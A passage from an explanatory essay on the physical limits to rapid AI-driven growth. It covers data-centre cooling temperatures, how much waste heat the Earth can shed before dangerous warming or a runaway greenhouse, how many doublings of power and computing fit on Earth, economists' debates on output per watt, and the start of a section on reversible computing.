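Hotter chips are easier to cool because heat flows by itself only from a warmer object to a cooler one. If the water leaving the chips is always warmer than the outside air, a data centre never needs a chiller. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at sites with cooling towers, water can enter the racks at 33 °C in every climate zone they studied, with chillers running for less than 0.5% of the year. Sites with dry coolers need a supply temperature of 49 °C. The one exception among the 57 cities was Abu Dhabi, which needed water one degree warmer in each case.

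Manufacturers are already close to the higher figure. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems can be cooled with water at up to 45 °C, which would let dry coolers provide nearly all the cooling on 77% of the world's land. Frore Systems, which makes cooling plates, claims its product works with water at 53 °C, which would make dry coolers sufficient almost anywhere.

A city would also need less coolant. If seawater entered at 10 °C and left at 60 °C, each cubic metre would carry away five times as much heat as in the earlier example, and a 1 TW city would need about 4,800 cubic metres a second instead of 24,000. The sea would still receive the same heat, but the tunnels could be far smaller. Hotter water is also more useful for heating. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) notes that large computers can supply liquid at 60 to 80 °C, and that the LUMI supercomputer in Finland heats thousands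 of homes in the town of Kajaani. But a 1 TW city would produce far more heat than people nearby could use.

Chips become less efficient as they heat up, however, because their transistors leak more current. Zhang and colleagues simulated sites with cooling towers, using measurements from present AI chips. Total electricity use was lowest with cooling water at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. Above those temperatures, the extra leakage wasted more power than the cooling system saved. Better cooling plates could reduce this leakage by keeping the chips cooler at a given water temperature.

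Hanson's molten salt would require a different kind of chip. Common salt coolants melt above 200 °C, and ordinary silicon processors stop working reliably well below that. Engineers have run simple silicon carbide circuits at around 500 °C, but nothing close to a modern AI chip. A heat pump could move heat from cooler chips into the salt, but raising it from 75 °C to 325 °C would take at least 0.7 joules of work for every joule removed, and the city would then have to get rid of that energy as well.

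## How much heat can the Earth shed?

Rivers, winds and seawater only move a city's heat to another part of the planet. Heat can leave the Earth only as infrared radiation, which all warm objects give off. Warmer objects radiate more, so if machines release extra heat, the Earth warms until it radiates that heat away too. How much power an economy can use on Earth therefore depends on how much warming is acceptable.

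### Early estimates

Near the end of *The effect of solar radiation variations on the climate of the Earth*, a paper mainly about ice ages, Budyko (1969) noted that all the energy people use turns into heat. At the growth rates of the time, he wrote, it would take less than two hundred years for this heat to become comparable with the energy arriving from the Sun. He thought it would probably prevent another ice age and melt the polar ice. His forecast requires energy use to grow by about 5% a year, but growth since the 1970s has been closer to 2%.

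The astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner made a similar calculation in 1975 but did not consider carbon dioxide. A 1977 report from the US National Academies compared the effects of waste heat and carbon dioxide, and concluded that carbon dioxide would probably limit fossil fuel use first. Within months, the carbon dioxide from a fire traps more heat than the fire released, according to Carnegie Science's *Greenhouse gas-caused warming felt in just months*. Waste heat becomes the main concern only in an economy that has largely stopped burning fossil fuels.

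Eric Chaisson, another astrophysicist, revived the subject in 2008. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), he calculates that 3 °C of warming would take about 4,800 terawatts of added heat, or 4% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Energy use growing by 2% a year would reach that level in about 280 years. In a Boston Globe article republished by Common Dreams (2009), critics replied that machines would become more efficient and that energy use might level off. If total energy use kept growing, greater efficiency would only delay the warming.

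The climate scientist Mark Flanner tested the effect in a full climate model in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009). He distributed each country's energy use according to where its people lived and released the heat into the lowest layer of the model's atmosphere. Heat at 2005 and 2040 levels caused no detectable continental-scale warming. A 2100 scenario with about 100 terawatts of heat, five times today's world power use, warmed some continents by 0.4 to 0.9 °C because most of the heat was concentrated in a few industrial regions.

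Chaisson's dates would not apply to an economy that doubles every year or every month, but his figures in watts would, because the amount of heat needed to keep the planet a degree warmer does not depend on how fast the economy grew.

### The energy balance

Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, studied how long a planet could stay habitable while its inhabitants used ever more energy. They start from one equation, which sets the heat that the surface gains equal to the heat that escapes:

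S/4 × (1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴

S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre. The equation divides S by four because the Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc of sunlight it intercepts. A is the albedo, the share of sunlight the planet reflects, which is about 0.3. Q is waste heat per square metre, averaged over the whole globe.

On the right, T is the average surface temperature in kelvin, now about 288 (15 °C), and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The factor τ accounts for greenhouse gases, which send part of the surface's radiation back down. The Earth absorbs 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, and its surface radiates 390, so τ is 238/390, or 0.61.

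The world uses 20 terawatts of power, which releases 0.04 watts of heat per square metre when averaged over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres. This heat warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

Rearranging the equation gives the heat needed for any temperature:

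Q = 238 × [(T/288)⁴ − 1]

For 1 K of warming, T is 289 and the term in brackets is 0.014. Q is then 3.3 watts per square metre, or 1.7 PW over the whole Earth, which is 85 times world power use. The same calculation gives about 5 PW for 3 K and about 18 PW for 10 K. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) used nearly the same equation and got 12 PW for 7 K and 22 PW for 12 K.

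### Climate feedbacks

These figures are too high because the calculation keeps A and τ constant while the planet warms. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a strong greenhouse gas, so τ falls. Snow and sea ice melt and expose darker ground and water, so A falls as well.

Climate scientists measure the combined effect of such feedbacks by how much the surface warms when carbon dioxide doubles. A doubling adds about 4 watts per square metre, which the blog post *limits to clean energy* (2008) compares with waste heat. Without feedbacks, this extra heat would warm the surface by 1.2 K. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of 3 K and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 K, based on temperature records, ancient climates and studies of individual feedbacks. At 3 K per doubling, each degree of warming takes only 1.3 watts per square metre, or 0.7 PW over the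 whole Earth. The likely range gives 0.5 to 0.8 PW per degree.

| Warming | Added heat, no feedbacks | Added heat, sensitivity of 3 K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 1.7 PW | 0.7 PW |
| 3 K | 5 PW | 2 PW |
| 6 K | 10 PW | 4 PW |
| 10 K | 18 PW | 7 PW |
| 12 K | 22 PW | 8 PW |

The last column assumes that a watt of waste heat warms the planet as much as a watt trapped by carbon dioxide. This should be roughly true of the global average, because rising air quickly spreads heat from the surface through the lower atmosphere. The lower rows are less certain, since feedbacks may strengthen as the planet warms.

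Balbi and Lingam checked their equation against Flanner's climate model simulations. For regions releasing 1.2 watts per square metre, the equation gave 0.36 K of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 K in the simulations. The agreement may be partly luck, because the equation leaves out both feedbacks, which would increase the warming, and the winds that carry heat away from an industrial region, which would reduce it.

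Greenhouse warming also reduces the amount of waste heat the Earth can take within a given temperature limit. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) sets a maximum of 7 °C for the two combined and assumes that greenhouse gases contribute 2 to 5 °C. That leaves 2 to 5 °C for waste heat, or about 1.4 to 3.4 PW with feedbacks included. An economy that burned coal to grow quickly at first would be able to use less power later.

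### The runaway greenhouse

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the thermal limit at the boiling point of water. The Earth would reach that temperature at about 220 PW according to the simple equation, but the climate would become unstable long before that.

Normally a warmer surface sends more radiation to space, which stops the warming. But when the air holds enough water vapour, it absorbs nearly all the infrared from the surface, and only the upper atmosphere radiates to space. Further warming at the surface then hardly increases the heat that escapes. The calculated maximum heat loss through an atmosphere saturated with water vapour is roughly 280 watts per square metre. If the Earth gained heat faster than that, it would keep warming until the oceans had evaporated, a process called a runaway greenhouse.

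The Earth now sheds 238 watts per square metre, which is about 42 watts per square metre below the limit, or 21 PW in total. Dry air over the subtropics lets more heat out and raises the limit, while melting ice and changing clouds could lower it. In climate models with a brighter Sun, the climate becomes unstable with anywhere from about 10% to more than 20% extra sunlight, equivalent to roughly 12 to 25 PW of waste heat.

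If the Earth gained 10 watts per square metre more than it lost, the oceans would take about 20,000 years to evaporate. Balbi and Lingam use a related threshold, the moist greenhouse, at a surface temperature of around 330 K (57 °C). At that point, water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks it apart and the hydrogen escapes into space. Losing the oceans this way would take even longer, but an average temperature of 57 °C would kill most plants and animals long before the water was gone.

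### How quickly the warming would arrive

The oceans also delay the warming. Heating the top 70 metres of the sea by 1 K takes about 10²³ joules, which 1.7 PW of waste heat would supply in about two years. The deep ocean takes centuries to warm fully.

A fast-growing economy could therefore raise its power use far past a safe level before temperatures rose much. Suppose power use doubled every month, from 1 to 16 PW in four months. The heat released would have warmed the upper ocean by only about 0.6 K. But if power use stayed at 16 PW, the surface would warm by nearly 5 K a year at first and end up at least 9 K hotter, even without feedbacks. Land would warm sooner than the sea, especially near the machines. If a government waited for the global temperature to rise before setting a limit, it would act too late. Governments would therefore have to limit the power supply itself.

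Warming from waste heat is easier to reverse than warming from carbon dioxide. Waste heat stops when the machines stop, and the surface would then lose much of the extra warmth over years and decades. Much of the carbon dioxide from burning coal stays in the air for centuries.

### Nuclear and solar power

Coal, oil, gas and uranium hold energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground, so using them adds heat to the climate. The same applies to fusion fuel from seawater. Wind turbines and dams take energy that was already moving through the air and water and would have become heat anyway. Solar power satellites that beamed energy down to the ground would add heat as a reactor does, because most of that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth. (Computers that stayed in space with their solar panels would avoid this.)

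Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that was already reaching the Earth, but they usually reflect less of it than the surface they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate the added heat from the difference. If panels cover a fraction f of the planet and have an albedo of Aₛ, the extra heat they absorb is S/4 × f × (A − Aₛ), and the total light they absorb is S/4 × f × (1 − Aₛ). Dividing the first by the second gives the heat added for each watt absorbed:

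(A − Aₛ) / (1 − Aₛ)

With a planetary albedo of 0.3 and a panel albedo of 0.1, this comes to 0.22 watts. Balbi and Lingam call the result a lower bound because the calculation treats all the absorbed light as useful power. A panel that turns 25% of the light it absorbs into electricity adds 0.22/0.25, or about 0.9 watts of heat per useful watt.

If a square metre of bare ground receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight and has an albedo of 0.3, it reflects 60 watts. A solar panel covering it reflects only 20 watts, so the panel adds 40 watts of heat. The panel absorbs 180 watts and turns 25% of that, or 45 watts, into electricity. The electricity becomes heat when someone uses it, but the ground would have turned that energy into heat anyway. Manufacturers normally measure efficiency against all the light that hits the panel. An efficiency of 25% measured that way would give 50 watts of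 electricity and 0.8 watts of added heat per useful watt.

Binder's film averages only 40 watts in the same sunlight. If its albedo were also 0.1, it would add about one watt of heat for each watt of output, or 1.5 watts for each watt delivered after losses in storage and transmission. A typical nuclear power station turns a third of its heat into electricity, so it adds about 3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. Solar power still causes less warming than nuclear power, but it does add heat, so *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) is wrong to call it "thermodynamically safe".

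#### Deserts and oceans

How much solar panels change the sunlight a site absorbs depends on how reflective the surface was before. The planetary albedo of 0.3 is a poor guide to this, because much of that reflection comes from clouds, which panels on the ground do not replace. The table uses typical surface albedos and assumes that panels have an albedo of 0.1 and convert 25% of all incoming light to electricity.

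| Surface under the panels | Albedo | Heat added per useful watt |
|---|---|---|
| Bright sand | 0.40 | 1.2 W |
| Bare soil or rock | 0.30 | 0.8 W |
| Grassland | 0.20 | 0.4 W |
| Forest | 0.12 | 0.1 W |
| Open ocean | 0.06 | −0.2 W |

Deserts are the worst of these sites for heat because their ground is bright. Open water is already darker than a panel, so a floating solar field would cool the planet slightly. The true differences are somewhat smaller, since the atmosphere would have absorbed some of the reflected light on its way out.

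Covering all the world's barren land with Binder's panels would generate 1.1 PW of power and, if that land has an average albedo of 0.3, add about as much heat. That heat would warm the Earth by about 0.7 K without feedbacks and 1.6 K with them.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that perfectly black solar panels could collect 69 PW before the planet warmed by 12 K, compared with 22 PW from sources that add all their energy as new heat. But this assumes that the panels turn all the light they collect into useful power. At 25% efficiency, they would deliver about 17 PW. Nuclear stations that released 22 PW of heat would deliver about 7 PW of electricity, so solar power could still supply two to three times as much. With feedbacks included, both limits would be less than half as high.

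### Reflecting more sunlight

An economy could offset its waste heat by making the Earth absorb less sunlight. Each petawatt of added heat would require reflecting another 0.8% of the sunlight that the planet now absorbs.

The simplest method is to brighten the ground. Painting bare soil white could raise its albedo from 0.3 to 0.8, which would reflect another 100 watts per square metre in sunny places. Offsetting 1 PW of heat would then take at least 10 million square kilometres, more than a third of the world's barren land. Solar power would require less whitening. A square metre of panel on bare soil adds 40 watts of heat, which about 0.4 square metres of white ground would offset.

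Better panels could avoid most of the problem. Roughly a fifth of the energy in sunlight is infrared that ordinary solar cells cannot convert. A coating that reflected only this part would raise a panel's albedo to about 0.3, close to the Earth's own, without reducing its output. Mullan and Haqq-Misra point out that panels as reflective as the planet add no heat. The coating would have to be very thin and cheap to suit Binder's film, which the economy would replace every year.

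Aircraft could also spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Particles from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo reduced absorbed sunlight by about 3 watts per square metre at the peak of their effect, enough to offset 1.5 PW. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If the flights stopped while the machines kept running, the warming would return within years. Sunshades in space would avoid the need for particles, but offsetting each petawatt would take about a million square kilometres of shades.

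None of these methods would restore the old climate exactly. Machines release heat at night and in winter, when there is little or no sunlight to reflect, so rainfall and seasons would change even if the average temperature were restored. Shading the whole planet would also reduce the output of solar panels and the light available to plants.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra are right that reflecting sunlight cannot remove the limit, but it can raise the limit a great deal. At its present temperature and with its present greenhouse gases, the Earth radiates about 121 PW. If shades blocked all sunlight, machines could release that much heat, about 6,000 times world power use, without warming the planet. All the power would have to come from reactors or space, and nothing could grow outdoors.

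### Accepting a hotter planet

Machines could tolerate much more warming than people can, and Hanson's ems would not need a living biosphere. A data centre with dry coolers would have to run its cooling water about one degree warmer for each degree of warming outdoors. With 12 K of warming, the water temperature would rise from 49 °C to 61 °C, and the chips would leak more current.

With climate feedbacks, 2 PW of waste heat brings 3 K of warming, which is already dangerous for people, and a runaway greenhouse could begin at 12 to 25 PW. An economy that ignored living things could therefore use only about six to twelve times as much power as one that stopped at 3 K. Past the runaway threshold, the Earth's temperature would no longer stabilize unless machines also reflected sunlight or removed the oceans.

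People and wildlife can tolerate much less warming. Balbi and Lingam cite ecological models in which a rapid warming of about 6 K causes biodiversity to collapse, because species that could survive the heat lose other species they depend on. With climate feedbacks, 4 PW of waste heat would be enough to cause that much warming.

Humans can tolerate only so much warming because they rely on sweating to stay cool. A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and has to lose it through the skin. If the air is too hot and humid, sweat cannot evaporate fast enough to carry the heat away, and even a healthy person in the shade eventually dies. Mullan and Haqq-Misra cite an estimate that this would make parts of the tropics unlivable after about 7 K of warming, and most of today's inhabited land after about 12 K.

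Mullan and Haqq-Misra also consider moving everyone into climate-controlled buildings. A rich economy could afford the electricity, since cooling ten billion people with a kilowatt each would take only 10 terawatts. It could also grow food indoors, though that would take much more power. But it could not air-condition forests or coral reefs, and many people would refuse to live indoors so that others could run more computers. Nor could they escape a hotter planet by living elsewhere, as they could with a hot em city.

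### Is heat already a limit on AI?

Zhu and Zhu argue that in the coming decades, heat will limit AI more than a lack of data or money will. They describe the world's heat output as today's level, minus the waste that AI eliminates by managing the economy better, plus the heat from the computers. In one example, finding the best routes for 40,000 large ships takes tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing, while poor routes burn tens of thousands of tonnes of extra fuel. They expect such savings to outweigh the heat from computing at first, but fear that an automated economy would then expand until its heat reached the Earth's limit.

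Zhu and Zhu compare four paths. Without AI, energy use grows until ecosystems collapse. With AI, society could save energy and release less heat than today, use the saved energy for more computing and return to about today's level, or expand until it nearly reaches the limit. They prefer the middle AI path, with total heat never exceeding the present level.

The argument omits a value for the limit and looks much weaker with one included. Data centres use about 55 gigawatts, or 0.0001 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Their power use would have to grow about 30,000-fold to release 1.7 petawatts. At the 2025 growth rate of 17%, that would take about 65 years. It would take about 25 years if the power use of all data centres grew by 50% a year, as it did for those built for AI. Heat could become a limit within decades, but only if exceptionally fast growth continued throughout.

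Everything humanity does today releases about 20 terawatts, so even if AI eliminated all of it, the savings would be little more than 1% of 1.7 PW. Zhu and Zhu also write that the Earth is already shedding heat at close to its maximum rate, but a surface only 1 K warmer would shed another 0.7 PW, even after feedbacks. The present rate is therefore a far stricter cap than the heat balance requires. World power use could grow more than thirtyfold before its heat warmed the planet by 1 K, provided the new power stations released no greenhouse gases.

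## How many doublings fit on Earth?

A thirtyfold increase in world power use is only about five doublings. The table shows how many doublings it would take to get from the present 20 terawatts to each limit on land, materials and heat, calculated as log₂(limit ÷ present use). It also shows how long those doublings would take at three rates: the world economy's recent 15 years per doubling, Binder's 17 months with today's solar panels, and Shulman's one month.

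| Limit | Power | Doublings from 20 TW | At 15 years each | At 17 months each | At 1 month each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat for 1 K of warming, with feedbacks | 0.7 PW | 5.1 | 77 years | 7.3 years | 5.1 months |
| Solar fields displace farms; known nickel and copper run short | 1 PW | 5.6 | 85 years | 8.0 years | 5.6 months |
| Heat for 1 K of warming, no feedbacks | 1.7 PW | 6.4 | 96 years | 9.1 years | 6.4 months |
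| Heat for 3 K of warming, with feedbacks | 2 PW | 6.6 | 100 years | 9.4 years | 6.6 months |
| All land under solar panels | 6 PW | 8.2 | 123 years | 11.7 years | 8.2 months |
| Runaway greenhouse could begin | 12–25 PW | 9.2–10.3 | 138–154 years | 13–15 years | 9–10 months |
| All sunlight that the Earth intercepts | 174 PW | 13.1 | 196 years | 18.5 years | 13.1 months |

Some rows count electricity and others count heat, but correcting for this would change the results by at most a doubling or two. The 15-year column uses a faster growth rate than the historical one. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, world energy use rose by 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, which doubles it about every 32 years. At that pace, reaching 1 PW would take about 180 years.

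The highest limit in the table is about 250 times the lowest, which is only about eight doublings. An economy that doubled every month would go from causing 1 K of eventual warming to possibly causing a runaway greenhouse in four or five months.

### Computing has further to grow

Data centres account for only 0.3% of world power use, so computing can double many more times than the whole economy can. Its power use would reach 20 TW after 8.5 doublings, 1 PW after 14.1 and the full 174 PW after 21.6. These totals assume that computers end up using nearly all the power. If mines, factories and transport took half of it, each total would fall by one doubling.

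Better conventional chips could add about 8.4 doublings to this. The amount of computing could then double 22 times, or grow about six million-fold, before data centres used 1 PW.

The early doublings would hardly affect the world's energy supply. After three doublings, data centres would use only about 2% of the power that humanity uses today. A government that watched only total energy use could therefore miss most of the growth in digital minds.

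### From doublings to dates

Nachtrieb and Smith express the same arithmetic as t = k/r, where t is the time left before energy demand reaches a limit, r is the continuous growth rate of demand, and k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to present demand. Each doubling of demand that fits below the limit adds 0.69 to k. If the limit is all the sunlight that the Earth intercepts, k is 9.1, so demand would reach the limit in 910 years if it grew at 1% a year and in about 60 years if it grew at 15%. At one doubling a month, r is 8.3 a year and the time falls to 13 months.

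They also calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. They get a k of about 10, or 14.4 doublings, apparently by assuming that the planet starts at 255 K, the temperature it would have if its atmosphere trapped no heat. If it starts at the actual 288 K, boiling takes about 220 PW, half as much heat as under their apparent assumption, and k is 9.3, or 13.4 doublings. At 15% growth, this correction brings boiling forward by less than five years.

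A bigger problem is that Nachtrieb and Smith apply 15% a year, the recent growth rate of data centres, to all the energy the world uses. They project that AI will not use as much electricity as everything else combined until about 2050, so total demand could not grow at 15% before then. If only data centres grew at that rate, starting from 55 gigawatts, they would take about a century to release 220 PW, rather than the paper's 67 years. Nachtrieb and Smith accept that growth might slow anyway, for example because electricity became expensive or developers ran out of text to train on.

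Fusion would add few doublings on Earth, even though its fuel is plentiful. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in seawater holds over twenty million times as much energy as all the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. At 15% growth, it would last for nearly 32 doublings. But in the last year before it ran out, reactors would release about 75 million petawatts of heat, and the Earth's surface would have to reach about 7,000 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun, to radiate it away. In their simulation, demand grows until the deuterium runs out in 2200, although by their own heat calculation, water would boil long before then.

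### A million watts per person

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman estimates how many digital minds the energy supply could run for each human. He supposes that people capture 5% to 10% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, or use about as much energy from other sources, and rounds this to a million watts per person. That would be enough for either 50,000 brain-equivalents, if each needed only the brain's 20 watts, or 10,000 robots that each used 100 watts, as a human body does.

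A million watts each for 8.3 billion people comes to 8.3 PW, or 8.7 doublings from today. Binder's panels could not supply that much even if they covered all the land on Earth, so some would have to float on the sea. Fusion reactors supplying this power would add at least 8.3 PW of heat, enough for about 12 K of warming once climate feedbacks are included, while floating panels would add almost no heat.

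The number of minds depends even more on the hardware. Binder's server uses 400 watts per brain-equivalent, so a million watts per person would run 2,500 minds each. If a mind needed 10¹⁸ operations a second, the same power and hardware would run only two or three. At the efficiency ceiling for conventional chips, about 0.2 watts per mind by Carlsmith's central estimate, each person could have five million. An economy that stopped at 2 PW to limit warming to 3 K would have about a quarter of Shulman's energy budget, which is only two fewer doublings.

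Shulman also values this labour at $100 an hour, so a digital mind that worked every hour of the year would earn $876,000. He rounds this up to nearly a million dollars and concludes that each person's energy budget could support more than $50 billion of skilled mental work a year. Without the rounding, the figure is $44 billion.

Multiplying that by 8.3 billion people gives about three million times the world's present output, or 21.5 doublings. Energy growth accounts for only 8.7 of these. The other 12.8 come from assuming that 20 watts of computing can produce as much value as a well-paid professional does today. The world economy now produces about $6 a year for each watt it uses, while Shulman's digital minds would produce about $44,000.

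Shulman says he is using today's prices, which would not last. Employers pay $100 an hour because skilled people are scarce. He notes that doubling computing has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. If that continued, the 14 doublings that would take data centres to 1 PW would increase revenue about sevenfold.

He expects the ratio to rise to one or more once AI can do nearly every job, because a country with twice as many people can produce at least twice as much with enough buildings and equipment. This is a good reason to expect output to grow roughly in line with the number of digital minds and machines, but not a reason to value the last of 50,000 minds at the wage of the first.

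### How much must efficiency add to reach twenty doublings?

In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson thought the economy could double twenty times in two years. If energy use grew in proportion, it would reach 21,000 PW, about 120 times the sunlight that the Earth intercepts. An economy on Earth could grow that much only if it produced far more per watt.

| Power available | Doublings from more power | Doublings needed from output per watt | Required increase in output per watt |
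|---|---|---|---|
| 1 PW | 5.6 | 14.4 | 21,000-fold |
| 1.7 PW | 6.4 | 13.6 | 12,000-fold |
| 6 PW | 8.2 | 11.8 | 3,500-fold |
| 174 PW | 13.1 | 6.9 | 120-fold |

Such gains have little precedent. The physicist Tom Murphy (2022) reports in *Limits to economic growth* that the energy used per dollar of world output has fallen by about 1.1% a year. At that pace, output per watt doubles every 63 years. Even at the recent pace of chips, one doubling every 2.7 years, the 6.9 doublings in the last row would take about 19 years. To fit them into Hanson's two years, output per watt would have to double every three and a half months.

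The 8.4 doublings left in conventional chips would be enough for the last row, but more than three too few for an economy that covers all land with panels. They also apply only to computing, and other machines have less room to improve. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. He expects much less than a tenfold improvement in most uses of energy.

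Suppose an economy used half its power for computing and half for everything else. If computing became so efficient that it took almost no energy, and everything else became ten times as efficient, the economy would use a twentieth as much energy for the same output. Output could then double only about 4.3 times before energy use returned to its original level. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) similarly predicts that information technology will speed up efficiency gains only until they saturate.

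An economy can also raise output per watt by changing what it produces. Murphy's earlier blog post *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) separates efficiency gains from growth in activities that use little energy, such as finance and other services. If digital minds spent most of their income on software, advice and virtual goods, output could grow much faster than the use of steel or fuel. Hanson's twenty doublings would be easier to reach in an economy where minds mostly trade with each other than in one that builds a million times as many houses and cars. Either economy would have to make most of the change within two years, which still looks implausible.

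### Can output keep outgrowing energy?

Nobody in this debate thinks energy use on Earth can grow forever. The disagreement is about how long output could keep growing after energy use levels off. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* accepts that its limit on world output would not apply if the economy could grow without using more energy.

Murphy argues that such growth would have to stop fairly soon. In his example, physical activities make up half the economy when they stop growing, while the whole economy keeps growing tenfold each century. Their share falls to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food, energy and materials would then cost almost nothing relative to incomes. Murphy finds this absurd, because people cannot live without these things and one rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. He concludes that scarce necessities must keep some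 minimum share of spending. If that minimum were 25%, he calculates, the economy could double only once after physical growth ended.

His premise is reasonable but does not support the conclusion. A resource can keep its share of spending while the economy grows, as long as its price rises too. If a new invention let each watt produce twice as much value, buyers would be willing to pay about twice as much per watt, and energy's share need not fall. Statisticians usually weight each sector's growth by its share of spending. If physical goods kept a 25% share and their output never grew, while everything else grew by 2% a year, total output would still grow by 1.5% a year. Growth would stop only if people ran out of ways to get more value from the same energy.

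#### How soon would a limit matter?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, say that limited energy and land must eventually limit output. But they estimate that energy use could grow by a factor of about 1,000 and built-up land by a factor of about 100, so output could grow at least a hundredfold with no gain in efficiency. At 30% a year, the growth rate they consider, that would take about 18 years.

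They use a quarter of the normal value for sunlight and twice the normal value for world energy use, which understates the room for growth by a factor of eight, or three doublings. Built-up land covers 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million habitable square kilometres, which leaves room for slightly less than the hundredfold growth they claim. Neither correction changes their conclusion that these limits are unlikely to prevent a period of very fast growth. At one doubling a month, hundredfold growth would take less than seven months.

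They also model an economy that can copy only some of its resources because the rest are fixed. Growth in this model can keep accelerating if doubling all the workers and machines raises output by at least 60%, because new ideas make up the difference. They think today's economy easily exceeds this threshold, but energy is now a small part of most companies' costs, and firms can buy more of it. In an economy that already used all the available power, there would be none left for extra computers, so doubling them might add almost nothing to output.

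In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond doubts that ideas would make up the difference for long. He cites research showing that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to sustain the same growth in output per person. He expects AI to bring a dramatic but temporary acceleration, followed by a very high standard of living that rises ever more slowly. The evidence supports him on diminishing returns, but it comes from an economy where the number of researchers grew slowly. If the number of digital researchers doubled every year, they could offset diminishing returns many times over until they ran short of power.

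#### How much can one mind enjoy?

Hammond also argues that human demand is finite because people can take in only so much through their senses. The comedian Jay Leno owns many more cars than most people could afford, but he has only 24 hours a day to drive them. In a virtual world, anyone could own a thousand cars for the price of the electricity. People might be much happier, yet measured output could fall because they would buy fewer real things. Hammond doubts that 30% growth in output would mean anything in such a world.

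This argument is strongest if only humans count as consumers. Even then, Erdil and Besiroglu point out, raising everyone to the living standards of the richest people in their country would increase output by orders of magnitude without any new technology. That could allow many doublings before satiation became a problem. If digital minds also have wants and incomes, each new mind adds demand. But more minds need more power, so with a fixed power supply this growth can continue only while the power needed per mind keeps falling.

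In *Limits to growth*, Hanson (2009) reached a similar conclusion about the very long run by counting atoms. If the economy kept doubling every 15 years for 10,000 years, it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰. The galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's living standards.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that atoms do not limit how good a life can be. He imagined a universe containing one person and an excellent virtual reality machine in which whatever the person thinks happens. Caplan asked why we shouldn't call that person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours if they regard virtual reality as a good substitute for the real thing.

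Hanson answered by considering what people would risk for such a life. In his example, a very poor and moderately risk-averse person can either become twenty times richer for certain or gamble on a living standard 10¹⁴⁰ times higher. If the second life were that much better, the person should prefer the gamble even with a one in 10⁶⁹ chance of winning. Almost nobody would accept those odds for any virtual reality. Even one that provides anything people can imagine may not let them enjoy it without limit. The exact odds depend on the assumed attitude to risk, but Caplan's claim requires people to accept extremely long ones.

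Hanson extended the argument in *The Age of Em*. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* quotes his claim that another million years of growth at the last century's rate would multiply the economy by 10³⁰⁰⁰, though a 15-year doubling time would give about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. He expects useful inventions to become much harder to find, and improvements in art and entertainment to reach their limits perhaps a little later. Virtual worlds could become more detailed forever, but minds like ours would gain less and less from the extra detail. Hanson therefore predicts extremely fast growth in the em era and an eventual end to growth.

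The main uncertainty is how much output can grow before then. Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, collects several estimates of the most physics could allow. For example, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in theory be forty orders of magnitude faster than computers at the time. Vinding acknowledges that real machines are unlikely to get anywhere near such limits. He gives some weight to the objection that past predictions of limits failed because people invented ways around them, but he thinks limits based on well-tested physical laws are much more reliable than old forecasts about food or minerals.

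Economists can usually ignore limits this remote, because at today's growth rate the economy would double only about twice in the next three decades. At one doubling a month, it would double 120 times in a decade. Lloyd's forty orders of magnitude are about 133 doublings, which would take more than 250 years if computers doubled in speed every two years, but only 11 years at one doubling a month.

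## What would reversible computing change?

Better conventional chips could add about 8.4 doublings of computing without using more power. After that, an economy at its heat limit could not run any more digital minds on conventional chips. Reversible computers could run more because they avoid erasing information, which lets them recover and reuse much of the energy in their circuits. But they save the most energy when they run slowly, so they need more hardware to do the same work at the same rate.

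### Computing without erasing

The physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing a bit must release heat, wondered whether a computer could instead keep a record of the information that each step would normally discard. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, he gave up on the idea because the records would soon fill the memory.

In 1973 Charles Bennett, a colleague at IBM, found a way to clear the records without erasing them. As the magazine Works in Progress describes it, the computer runs a program forwards while keeping its records, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards. This undoes the records one by one and returns the memory to its starting state, apart from the copied answer.

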